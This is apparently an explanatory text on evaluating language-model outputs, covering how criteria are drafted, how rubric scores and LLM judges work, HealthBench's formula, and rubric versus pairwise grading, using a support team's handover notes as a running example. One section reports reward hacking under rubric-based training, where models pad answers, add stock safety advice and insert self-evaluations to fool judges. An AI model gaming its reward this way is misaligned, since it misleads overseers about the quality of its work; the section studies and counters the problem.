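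The program also suggests clearer wording for vague criteria, merges those that overlap and splits those that cover too much. One user, who wanted to explain science to young children, had a criterion called "Engagingness". The program suggested replacing it with one criterion for simple language and another for creative elements such as analogies, either of which can appear without the other.

Twelve people tried EvalLM on two writing tasks, spending 35 minutes on each. They used the judge and the review tool for one task, and a version in which they had to judge the outputs themselves for the other.

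| Average per person | With help | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Different outputs evaluated | 20.4 | 10.1 |
| Prompts tested | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| Changes to criteria | 22.7 | 13.3 |
| Clarity of their own criteria (1 to 7) | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Satisfaction with the final prompt (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The paper's abstract says that people needed 59% fewer revisions with help. But 5.00 is 59% of 8.42, so the reduction was actually 41%.

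A study of twelve people from one institution can show that the tools changed how this group worked, but not that the results were better. The difference in satisfaction with the prompts could easily be due to chance, no outsider judged the prompts, and participants rated the clarity of their own criteria. Testing fewer prompts also isn't always an advantage. One participant preferred working by hand because she kept worrying about the judge's evaluations when she used it, and put less of her own thinking into the prompt.

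A separate test suggests that criteria need to fit the task. On 19 writing and role-playing requests, an LLM judge agreed with people's overall preferences 71% of the time when it used criteria adapted to each request, 64% with general criteria, and 70% with no separate criteria. With so few requests, the one-point difference between adapted criteria and no separate criteria means little, but general criteria did not improve agreement.

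### Choosing checks that match a person's grades

An LLM judge can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model it grades. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, therefore built EvalGen, which uses a person's grades to choose among automatic checks. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to.
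2. The user decides whether code or an LLM judge should check each criterion, and GPT-4 writes several candidate checks of that kind.
3. While the candidates run on all the outputs, the user grades some outputs with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. EvalGen alternates between outputs that look bad according to the candidates and outputs that look fine.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the grades.

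Each check either passes or fails an output, and a set of checks fails an output if any one of them does. EvalGen uses two measures of how well the checks match the grades:

Coverage = bad outputs that the checks fail / all bad outputs

False failure rate = good outputs that the checks fail / all good outputs

Suppose the support team grades ten notes. The six that get a thumbs-up have 38, 41, 45, 52, 58 and 85 words, and the longest covers a complaint about two separate orders. The other four get a thumbs-down. Two, with 120 and 160 words, fail because they are full of background. The third has 20 words and leaves out the refund, and the fourth has 48 words and a wrong date.

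| Check | Bad notes failed | Good notes failed | Coverage | False failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 60 words | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 50% | 17% |
| At most 100 words | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 50% | 0% |
| States what the customer wants | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 25% | 0% |
| Every date matches the thread | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 25% | 0% |
| The last three checks together | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 100% | 0% |

EvalGen combines the measures into one alignment score, which is high only if coverage is high and the false failure rate (FFR) is low:

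Alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + 1 − FFR)

Both word limits are candidates for the same criterion. The 60-word limit scores about 0.63 and the 100-word limit about 0.67, so EvalGen would keep the 100-word limit, which catches the same bad notes but doesn't fail the note about two orders.

Both limits have only 50% coverage, even though they catch every note the team rejected for being too long. A thumbs-down applies to the whole note, so a length check's coverage falls when it misses a note rejected for a wrong date. Four of the nine people who later tried EvalGen asked to grade each criterion separately. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024), practitioners choosing between models similarly wanted results for each criterion instead of a single win rate.

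Adding a check can never lower either measure, because it can fail more outputs but can't pass one that another check has failed. A long list of checks may therefore reject a lot of good work. The perfect result in the last row proves little, since the team fitted the checks to these ten notes. The team would need to test them on new notes.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses its own criteria. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones, while SPADE's nine checks caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On 84 outputs containing information extracted from medical conversations, each system caught only 33% of the bad ones, though EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five.

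Human help with the criteria therefore improved coverage on one of the two tasks. The researchers both graded the outputs and chose EvalGen's criteria, so the criteria may have matched the grades better than an ordinary user's would.

### Why criteria change during grading

Nine practitioners then used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. In the task supplied, a model had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. But their median rating for how well the finished checks matched their grades was only 4 on a scale from 1 to 7.

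The main reason was that they were still unsure what they wanted. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people required the entities to be proper nouns. At first they rejected any output that broke this rule, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns.

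Everyone also had a rule against hashtags, but they didn't all mean the same thing by it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one person didn't want the model to extract Nike at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both got a check that looked for "#", which matched the second person's grades but not the first's. More grading couldn't fix this, because every candidate check was based on the same interpretation of the rule.

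People's criteria change as they look at and grade outputs, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. People need criteria to grade, but grading also helps them work out their criteria. Teachers do the same when they revise a marking scheme after seeing students' mistakes. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, one practitioner struggled because he had to define a good headline before seeing any of the models' headlines.

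A list of criteria is therefore only a draft until someone has tried it on real outputs. Many benchmarks and expert-labeled datasets assume that criteria are settled in advance, so they can miss faults their makers didn't foresee. Shankar and colleagues don't expect more grading time to solve the problem permanently, because a new model or prompt can produce new kinds of faults.

But changing a criterion doesn't always improve it. The people who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realized it was too strict, or may have adjusted their standards to what the model could do. The support team shouldn't relax "every date matches the thread" because a model often gets dates wrong. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who judged chatbots' answers over two rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate.

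The team can limit these risks by reading notes from both models before it settles the criteria. If it read only Model B's notes, it would probably write rules about background and wrong dates and might not think to check for omissions. Whenever it changes a criterion, it should also regrade the earlier notes. One EvalGen user twice gave a thumbs-down to an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades. Once the criteria are final, the team should compare the models on new notes, so that it doesn't pick the winner using the same notes that shaped the criteria.

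### Finding criteria that a team might miss

Published advice can supply criteria that users take for granted or don't know about. *EVALAGENT* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that turns a writing request into web searches. For a request to draft an academic talk, it might search for how to write an engaging one. For each search, a language model picks the five pages that seem most expert and relevant, then rewrites their advice as criteria for the request.

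Human judges called the web-based criteria obvious 58% of the time, and criteria that a language model wrote without searching 78% of the time. The judges also rated the web-based criteria slightly less useful, at 2.46 against 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 3. Wadhwa and colleagues then used three datasets to test what share of the criteria written or approved by people each method could find. Web searches alone found 50%, a language model asked for 60 criteria found 69%, and a combined list of about 55 criteria found 74%.

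The web therefore added a little to what a language model could suggest by itself. But published advice on handover notes might well recommend a full history of the complaint, which this team doesn't want. The team could treat the combined list as a source of ideas and delete most of it.

People's own revisions can go wrong in a different way. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 practitioners at one company to write and refine criteria for summaries, emails and answers to questions. They could run an LLM judge as often as they liked. When they scored outputs one at a time, 37% of their changes made a definition more specific.

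More specific criteria helped when a word was ambiguous. When people judged whether an emailed party invitation was "inclusive", some required it to mention many cultures' holidays, while others required it to mention none. One person took the word to be about money and checked that gifts stayed within a $40 limit. An LLM judge told only to look for an "inclusive" email would have had to choose among these meanings.

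But many criteria became so specific that they worked for only one article. For instance, one practitioner wanted the summary to describe a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with its price and date. The support team would make the same mistake if it wrote "says that the customer wants a refund" instead of "says what the customer wants". Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people several different inputs while they write criteria.

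Some practitioners also changed their own verdicts after reading the judge's explanations. The explanations may have pointed out something they had missed, or may just have been persuasive. A team that wants to test whether a judge matches the team's standards should record its own verdicts before looking at the judge's.

Seven of the 15 people preferred scoring outputs one at a time, mostly because it gave them more control and clearer results. Four preferred comparing outputs, and the other four said it depended on the task. One person who preferred comparison found it easier for summaries because the qualities of a good summary are so abstract.

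A score for each criterion still may not show what is wrong with an output. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that splits each output into relevant passages. For each criterion, an LLM judge labels what a passage does and rates it as positive or negative. In an explanation of immune cells for a child, for example, a sentence about cells shooting tiny guns might count as lively personification under "engagement" but as war imagery under "age appropriateness". Evalet groups similar labels from many outputs so users can see whether a problem recurs across them.

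Ten people used Evalet and a version of it that gave only an overall score and explanation for each output. They found an average of 3.4 problems with the judge's evaluations in 15 minutes with Evalet, compared with 2.3 in the other version. They found 2.7 problems in the outputs with Evalet and 3.6 with the other version, a difference that could be due to chance, but they felt more confident with Evalet that they could fix the ones they found. Their attempts to correct the judge were slightly more successful with Evalet on one task and less successful on the other.

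*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) objects that EvalLM and Evalet require users to state criteria at the start, although people discover criteria by working with outputs. The objection is fair, but a rough criterion may be enough to start. Some Evalet users said that seeing the labels helped them work out what a vague criterion should include.

Participants also said that the passages made them lose sight of the bigger picture, such as an output's structure. That could be a problem for support notes, because a judge can highlight a sentence of unnecessary background but has nothing to highlight when a note leaves out the refund.

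### Putting "concise" and "clear" into words

A word limit is the easiest way to make "concise" checkable. Code can apply the limit the same way every time, whereas people find word counts hard to judge by eye. In EvalLM, the LLM judge's explanations were also sometimes wrong about how long an output was.

But the ten notes show why a word limit isn't enough. The 20-word note that leaves out the refund passes both limits, while the good 85-word note about two orders fails the lower one. Raising the limit to 100 fixes that case, but also allows a 90-word note about a simple refund that is half background.

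A length limit set relative to the source has a similar weakness. One EvalAssist user defined a succinct summary as about 20% of the article's length. By that rule, a 300-word complaint thread should get a 60-word note, and a 2,000-word thread should get a 400-word note. But the second thread may be longer only because the customer had to request the same refund six times.

These rules fail because they measure word count without regard to what the words are for. Some of the revisions that users accepted in EvalLM named a reader or a purpose. One required vocabulary and sentence structure suitable for a young child, and another required an explanation detailed enough to show why a proposed angle offered a different view of a news story. For the support team, the reader is the colleague who takes over the case, and the purpose is to let that colleague act on it.

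| Quality | Criterion | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | Everything in the note could affect what the colleague taking over the case does next. Other background counts against the note, even if it is accurate. | A person or an LLM judge |
| Clarity | After one reading, and without opening the thread, that colleague can say what the customer wants and what to do next. | A colleague who hasn't seen the thread, or an LLM judge |
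| Length | A note of more than 100 words needs a second look. | Code |

The 85-word note passes the conciseness criterion, because the colleague has to deal with both orders, and the 90-word note about a simple refund fails it. The 20-word note passes on conciseness because it contains nothing superfluous, but fails on clarity because the colleague can't tell that the customer wants a refund. The team needs both criteria, because a model judged only on conciseness could do well by leaving out things the colleague needs to know.

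The 48-word note with the wrong date may be concise and clear, so neither criterion catches the error. The team still needs its separate check that every date matches the thread.

The warning about background is there because EvalLM's judge often compared how detailed two outputs were when the criterion was about something else. A judge that does the same might reward Output B for details the team doesn't want.

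A note's length is now a reason to reread it rather than reject it. One EvalGen user similarly suggested plotting the lengths of a batch of outputs and reading the unusual ones to see whether the model had started to ramble. In its prompt, the team can still ask for notes of at most 60 words if most cases need no more.

To test whether a note is clear, the team can give it to a colleague who hasn't seen the thread and ask what the customer wants and what should happen next. Someone who has read the thread then checks the answers. This takes longer than asking whether the note is clear, but a note that only sounds clear is less likely to pass.

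None of these studies tested whether criteria that name a reader and a purpose work better than a word limit, so the case for them rests on examples like these. Such criteria also require more judgment, and an LLM judge may not apply them as written. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), judges usually kept their verdict even when researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion.

Before the team relies on a judge, two members can apply the criteria separately to the same notes. Suppose one marks a sentence about the customer's two earlier complaints as unnecessary, while the other keeps it because a third complaint goes to a manager. They disagree about how the team handles repeat complaints, and once the team settles that, it can add the answer to the criterion.

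## Scoring outputs against written criteria

Once the support team has settled its criteria, a person or an LLM judge reads each note and decides, one criterion at a time, whether the note meets it. Each criterion carries points, and a note's score is the total for the criteria it meets.

### General scales and criteria for one test item

Some rubrics apply the same scales to every output. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, cites FLASK (2024) as a method that grades models skill by skill. Tiwari's own rubric is also general and applies to both math problems and writing. It covers correctness, instruction following, relevance and completeness, clarity and coherence, and writing constraints. Such scales allow comparisons across tasks, but each grader has to decide what "clarity" requires of a support note, for example.

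HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, has separate criteria for each conversation it tests. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. PRBench also has separate criteria for each of its law and finance questions.

The support team's rubric falls between these two kinds. It covers only one task, but it applies to every complaint thread, so nobody has to write new criteria for each one.

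A third approach is to train a judge that accepts whatever rubric a user supplies. *CSPF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two open models of this kind. Prometheus 2 can either score one output or compare two. R3, a later model, outputs an explanation with each score.

### HealthBench's formula

A HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points go to things an answer should do, and negative points to things it should avoid, such as giving misinformation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives the formula for one answer:

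Score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points available

An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative ones scores 1. Meeting a negative criterion means making the mistake it describes, which lowers the numerator, so a bad answer can score below zero.

Published accounts differ on how to handle negative scores. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* changes each negative score to 0 before averaging. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) averages first and then limits only the average to the range from 0 to 1. If one answer scores 0.9 and another −0.3, the first method gives 0.45 and the second 0.30. The difference matters for a model that is usually good but occasionally harmful, because the first method scores a harmful answer the same as a useless one.

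### The two support notes

Suppose the team gives its criteria these points. The word limit matches the length that the team asks for in its prompt.

| Criterion | Points | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States what the customer wants | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Dates and amounts correct | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| At most 60 words | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Includes material staff do not need | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Total out of 10 | | 10 | 1 |

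The notes score 1.0 and 0.1 under HealthBench's formula. Output B loses four points for the wrong date, two for its length and three for the background, so the team can see what to fix.

The total alone is less informative. The 20-word note that omits the refund gets 6 points because its dates are correct and it is short. The 48-word note with the wrong date also gets 6. A colleague who reads the first note will notice that something is missing and open the thread, but one who reads the second may act on the wrong date.

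Averaging over many notes doesn't solve this. Suppose Model D leaves out the customer's request in 20 of 100 notes, Model E gets a date wrong in 20 of 100, and all their other notes are perfect.

| Share of notes | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| State what the customer wants | 80% | 100% |
| Dates and amounts correct | 100% | 80% |
| At most 60 words | 100% | 100% |
| Include material staff do not need | 0% | 0% |
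| Average score out of 10 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The team should report the result for each criterion and use the total only as a summary. These results show whether a new prompt fixed one problem by causing another.

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), for example, gives each dimension of an answer its own score out of 100. On some dimensions it also separates omissions from errors. A criterion earns full points if the answer meets it, half if the answer partly meets it and none if the answer omits it, while an error subtracts half the points. One answer met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored (1 + 1.5)/7, or about 36 out of 100. Under this scheme, a support note with a wrong date would score lower than one with no date, which suits a team whose staff can look up a missing date.

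Averages can also hide how badly a model sometimes performs. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but that their worst-case performance was about a third lower and emergencies were among their weak points.

### How well judges apply a single criterion

All these scores depend on someone deciding correctly whether an output meets a criterion, and even experts often disagree about that. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, pairs of physicians checked model answers against 911 criteria and agreed on 75.6% of them. Over 78 cases, the scores from the two physicians' verdicts differed by an average of 0.235, where 1 is a perfect score.

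Simple agreement can make a judge look better than it is. Physicians in one large HealthBench dataset marked 77% of criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time without reading anything. Researchers therefore often use macro-F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026) defines as the plain average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". For each verdict:

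F1 = 2 × times both gave the verdict / (times the judge gave it + times the physician gave it)

The judge that always answers "met" gets about 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only about 0.44.

By this measure, good LLM judges are roughly as reliable as a second physician. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) puts HealthBench's original judge, GPT-4.1, at 0.709, close to the agreement between physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested an open model, Gemma-4-31B, on 29,511 physician-labeled judgments. The model reached 0.698, while physicians scored the same way against their colleagues reached 0.672. But on 52 cases in *JHealthBench-L*, judges reached 0.667 to 0.674 and physicians 0.728. The three samples differ, so these numbers can't show which judge is best.

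Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient shifts the average. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five judges with physicians on 6,853 verdicts from the dataset. The physicians had marked 77% of the criteria as met. GPT-5's rate was nearly 19 points lower, while the largest open models' rates were higher than the physicians'. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites another benchmark where changing the judge moved three of four models' pass rates by 9 to 22 percentage points. Human graders have the same problem. In one production program, two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations.

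Subtracting a constant doesn't correct for this. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for one conversation but stricter on HealthBench's 34 general ones. A team comparing models should use the same judge for all of them. It should also check the judge's verdicts against the team's own, separately for criteria that notes meet and criteria that they fail, because a lenient judge can agree with the team on the first group while missing the failures the team most needs to find.

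### Consistent judges that are often wrong

A judge model giving the same score repeatedly is not evidence that the score is right. Tiwari had nine people score 300 answers from 0 to 100, and had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score each answer three times with the same rubric. LLaMA gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But LLaMA's scores correlated with the people's average scores at only 0.275, and Qwen's at only 0.340. LLaMA's scores also averaged 23 points higher than the people's, and Qwen's almost 10 points higher.

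The people agreed almost perfectly (average correlation 0.967), so human disagreement doesn't explain the gap. But both judges are small and old by current standards, the answers came from a version of GPT-2, and the judges gave one overall score instead of a verdict on each criterion. Current judges are probably much better. Consistency still doesn't show that a judge is right, since one that misunderstands "material staff do not need" in the same way every time will be perfectly consistent.

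Training a model as a rubric judge doesn't guarantee good results either. Zhang and colleagues tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Prometheus 2 and R3 on votes from Arena's site. The judges picked the preferred answer 58.3% and 56.2% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Skywork-V2-8B, a model trained to predict preferences without a rubric. The test measures agreement with overall preferences, though, and a judge can apply a criterion correctly and still disagree with voters who cared about something else.

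People can also correct a judge's verdicts instead of starting from scratch. In *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) gave human graders a language model's draft evaluations to edit. Agreement between the graders rose from 0.64 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The drafts may have prevented careless mistakes, but graders who all start from the same draft also tend to share its errors.

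### Whether a judge can recognize what is unnecessary

Conciseness may be harder to judge than other qualities. The best evidence comes from spoken descriptions of university lecture slides for blind and low-vision students, which have to fit into short pauses without repeating the lecturer. In *AD4EDU*, Psychias and Gao (2026) wrote 45 rules for such descriptions, based partly on professional guidelines. They then made 250 pairs of descriptions with the same facts, in which only one description broke a rule. Each broken rule belonged to one of six categories: style, technical terms, length, faithfulness, non-redundancy, or making clear what the lecturer is pointing at.

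An LLM judge, GPT-5.5, scored the descriptions in all six categories without knowing which category differed. It found the defect in over 85% of pairs for five categories but in only 62.1% for non-redundancy. Length was among the five, so the judge could usually tell when a description was too long for the pause but often missed when one repeated the lecturer.

A judge can check length using only the description and the limit, but to check redundancy it also needs information about what the listener already knows. The support team's −3 criterion is even harder to judge because it depends on what staff will do with the note. The team could help by giving the judge the information the colleague can already see in the ticketing system, and by having a person recheck some of its verdicts on this criterion.

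Psychias and Gao call their accuracy figures an upper limit, because they built the defects around the rubric's categories. Unnecessary material in real notes is probably less obvious.

Their study also shows that a judge can correctly apply a rule that the people it is meant to serve don't want. Four blind or low-vision raters compared 400 pairs of descriptions. The judge's scores agreed with the raters' choices 89.1% of the time on whether a description made clear what the lecturer was pointing at, but only 16.5% of the time on length, because the raters preferred the longer descriptions that the standard penalizes.

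The raters heard each description by itself, so a long one never drowned out the lecturer, and they might have chosen differently during a real lecture. They also agreed little with one another, and the length result is based on only 97 judgments. Still, the support team should ask staff to judge notes while handling real cases, when reading a long note takes time from other work.

### Missing, overlapping and badly weighted criteria

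Even a perfect judge can only apply the criteria it has. A note that records the request and the dates correctly but includes a false statement that the customer threatened to sue would score 10 out of 10 because no criterion covers the threat.

Li and colleagues looked for such gaps in criteria that GPT-3.5 had written for 252 everyday tasks. Experts found that only 0.58% of the criteria were missing, but they judged 79% of GPT-3.5's suggestions unnecessary and deleted them. The missing criteria could still be important. When a task asked for a brief description of a category of movies, GPT-3.5 proposed creativity and tone but not conciseness. It also ignored length when a task asked for a story of four or five sentences. Newer models may do better, but anyone who uses a model to draft a rubric should check whether the rubric covers length.

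Scores can't reveal a missing criterion, so the team should also read some notes that got full marks and ask whether a colleague could use them.

Overlapping criteria cause the opposite problem, because an output can lose points several times for the same fault. Output B loses two points for exceeding 60 words and three for unnecessary background, although most of its extra words are the background. The two criteria do differ, since the good 85-word note about two orders fails only the first. But if the team added checks for repetition and long sentences, conciseness would gradually outweigh accuracy without anyone deciding that it should.

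*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets with 129 criteria, avoids this by fixing the weight of each category in advance. Documentation and formulas have ten criteria each, but documentation counts for 4% of the score and formulas for 12%. Adding a criterion to a category doesn't increase the category's weight. If a criterion doesn't apply to a task, its weight goes to the others in its category. The support team could similarly give conciseness a fixed share of the score, regardless of how many checks measure it.

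Someone still has to choose the weights, and the wrong ones can rank the worse of two notes higher. The short note with the wrong date scores 6. The 90-word note about a simple refund, which is half background but entirely correct, scores 4 + 4 − 3, or 5. The team would surely prefer the second note. If the penalty for unnecessary material were one point instead of three, that note would score 7 and rank first. Before using its weights, the team should test them on a few pairs of notes where it already knows which one it prefers.

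Some faults are serious enough that no other quality should make up for them. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, object that averages dilute such errors. They tested how well models describe 1,038 detailed images, with about four essential facts and six easily mistaken details per image. A description that gets any essential fact wrong scores zero. Otherwise its score is the share of the details it gets right:

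Score = G × details right / all details

where G is 1 if every essential fact is right and 0 if not. Wei and colleagues report that their rubrics agree with human judgment better than conventional image-description benchmarks do, and that this rule increases the advantage.

The support team could give zero to any note that fails either four-point criterion and leave the other totals unchanged. The 90-word note would keep its 5 points and the note with the wrong date would get none. But the judge's mistakes would then affect scores more. If the judge wrongly failed 5% of good notes on each of the two criteria, and these errors were independent, nearly 10% of good notes would score zero. A zero also wouldn't show which criterion a note had failed, so the team would still need the profile.

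### Training a model to satisfy a rubric

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores each one against the rubric, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring ones. The model may learn to write better answers, or it may learn to raise its score without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

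*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case of rubric-guided training in which a judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become longer, less concise and less accurate. Criteria that rewarded a particular statement, such as one about how blood changes in pregnancy, carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight, so a longer answer with more claims had more chances to earn points. Another 8.4% was on criteria for safety statements, which the model could meet by adding standard advice to see a healthcare provider.

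*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result in medical consultation. After training against a rubric, the model wrote four times as much as before. When two judges compared answers without the rubric, one preferred the model's answers from before the training in about two pairs out of three, and the other did in nearly all. But the judges disagreed about science answers, and both preferred the trained model for dialogue and writing. So training on a rubric can work well, but the result seems to depend on the task and the criteria.

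The support rubric has the opposite weakness. It would give "Customer wants a refund" 10 out of 10 because the sentence states what the customer wants, contains no wrong dates or amounts, and is only four words long. But a colleague wouldn't know which order to refund. A model trained on this rubric might learn to leave out every date, since a missing date can't be wrong. The team could fix this by adding the clarity criterion it has already written, which requires that a colleague can tell what to do next without opening the thread.

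*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to prevent reward hacking during training. In its experiments, one judge scored answers against medical and science rubrics to train the models, and a stronger judge also graded the answers. Both judges' scores rose at first, but then diverged as the models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. The paper's method removes a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the model never has the same target for long. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best.

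Dropout would not help with the four-word note, which gets full marks whichever criteria remain, so the rubric itself has to change. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins and describes this as complementary to dropout. Developers can also add criteria against tricks they have already seen. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions models that tried to fool judges by including long evaluations of their own answers, and one research group responded with criteria that penalize this.

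Another remedy is to adjust the score for length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that HealthBench can reward longer answers because they have more opportunities to meet positive criteria. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points, on a scale of 100, for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. The adjustment moves GPT-6 Astra from third place to first and GPT-5.5 from second to fourth:

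| Model | Average length in characters | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 |

The models' scores are also now close together in these figures, which were revised in September 2026. OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for leading models, where differences in score no longer reflect much difference in quality. It recommends HealthBench Professional, a newer test of how models perform when clinicians use them, where GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 after adjustment and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5.

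Like the other weights, the length penalty depends on the task. At HealthBench's rate, Output B would lose only about 4 points out of 100 for being 115 words longer than Output A. The support team gives its word limit 20 points because its staff read many notes a day.

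## Rubrics and pairwise comparison tested on the same work

A rubric shows the support team what is wrong with Output B, but its total scores may still rank notes in the wrong order. A colleague who reads two notes and picks the better one might rank them more accurately without giving reasons. To find out which method ranks notes more accurately, researchers need people to judge the same outputs both ways, and they need a separate quality ranking to check both against.

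### Why examiners began to compare

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) traces the case for comparison to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published his law of comparative judgment in 1927. Thurstone observed that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can give either one a value. A teacher may waver between 62 and 68 for an essay but still be sure it is better than the next one. A strict teacher and a lenient one can also agree on which essay is better, even if they would mark it very differently.

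Education researchers, such as Alastair Pollitt in 2012, applied pairwise comparison to work that is hard to mark. They argued that an essay's quality can't always be separated into criteria, and that experienced markers recognize things like persuasiveness without being able to list them in advance. Marking by comparison also takes less concentration. But markers may agree only because they are responding to the same superficial feature, so agreement alone doesn't prove that they have found the better essay.

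Like Arena, examiners compare only some of the possible pairs and use a Bradley-Terry model to place all the essays on one scale.

### Thirty legal tasks at three levels

*JudgmentBench*, a study by researchers at Stanford University, Snorkel AI and the legal-software company Harvey, tested both methods with lawyers. The researchers took 30 tasks from Harvey's private collection, such as making a contract clause more favorable to a client or drafting questions for a first client interview. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. The rubrics awarded points for substance, structure and style, and subtracted points for faults such as made-up facts or irrelevant material.

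The researchers created the differences in quality by telling Claude Opus 4.6 to aim for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work in six respects: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, nuance and willingness to take a position. They deliberately kept the levels close. When GPT-5.4 compared neighboring levels, it picked the higher one 69 times out of 100 for one pair and 67 for the other.

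The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better output in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers switched methods from one task to the next, so nobody used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
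|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level output | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Comparison came closer to the intended order on both measures and took about 40% as long as the rubric. It also had the higher win rate with all eight LLM judges tested. The advantage was smallest among lawyers with at least 20 years' experience, whose win rates were 55.7% with comparison and 50.6% with the rubric, but there were only seven of them.

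### Why one gap looks so much larger

The two methods are 13 percentage points apart on win rate but 0.758 apart on rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The gaps differ so much because win rate is based on single judgments and rank correlation on many judgments combined.

For the win rate, a comparison counts as correct if the lawyer chose the output from the higher level. A pair of rubric scores counts as correct if the higher-level output got more points, and half correct if the scores tied. Random guessing would score 50%.

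For the rank correlation, the researchers first combined all the lawyers' judgments on a task. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices and averaged the rubric scores, which gave each level one value per method. They then compared the resulting order with the intended one. If no levels tie, only four results are possible:

- 1 if the order is right
- 0.5 if two neighboring levels trade places
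- −0.5 if the top or bottom level moves to the other end
- −1 if the order is reversed

The figures in the table are averages of these results over the 30 tasks.

Combining judgments magnifies a modest advantage. Each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons per task. If 17 lawyers each independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, the majority would choose it about 93% of the time. With a 54.2% chance each, the majority would choose it only about 64% of the time. The actual results were similar. Combined comparisons put two levels in the right order in 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the levels, while average rubric scores did so in 53% to 60%.

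When one member of the support team chooses between two notes, the win rate is the better guide, and it implies a wrong choice about a third of the time. A benchmark that collects many comparisons can get much closer to the right order. More graders help a rubric only if its criteria favor the better output on average. Otherwise, adding graders will make the average score converge on the wrong order.

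### Why the rubrics separated the levels so poorly

In about three quarters of cases, outputs from two different levels got the same points on a criterion. When the points differed, the better output was only slightly more likely to have scored higher. Excellent work scored higher than intermediate work on a criterion in 14.1% of cases and lower in 10.5%.

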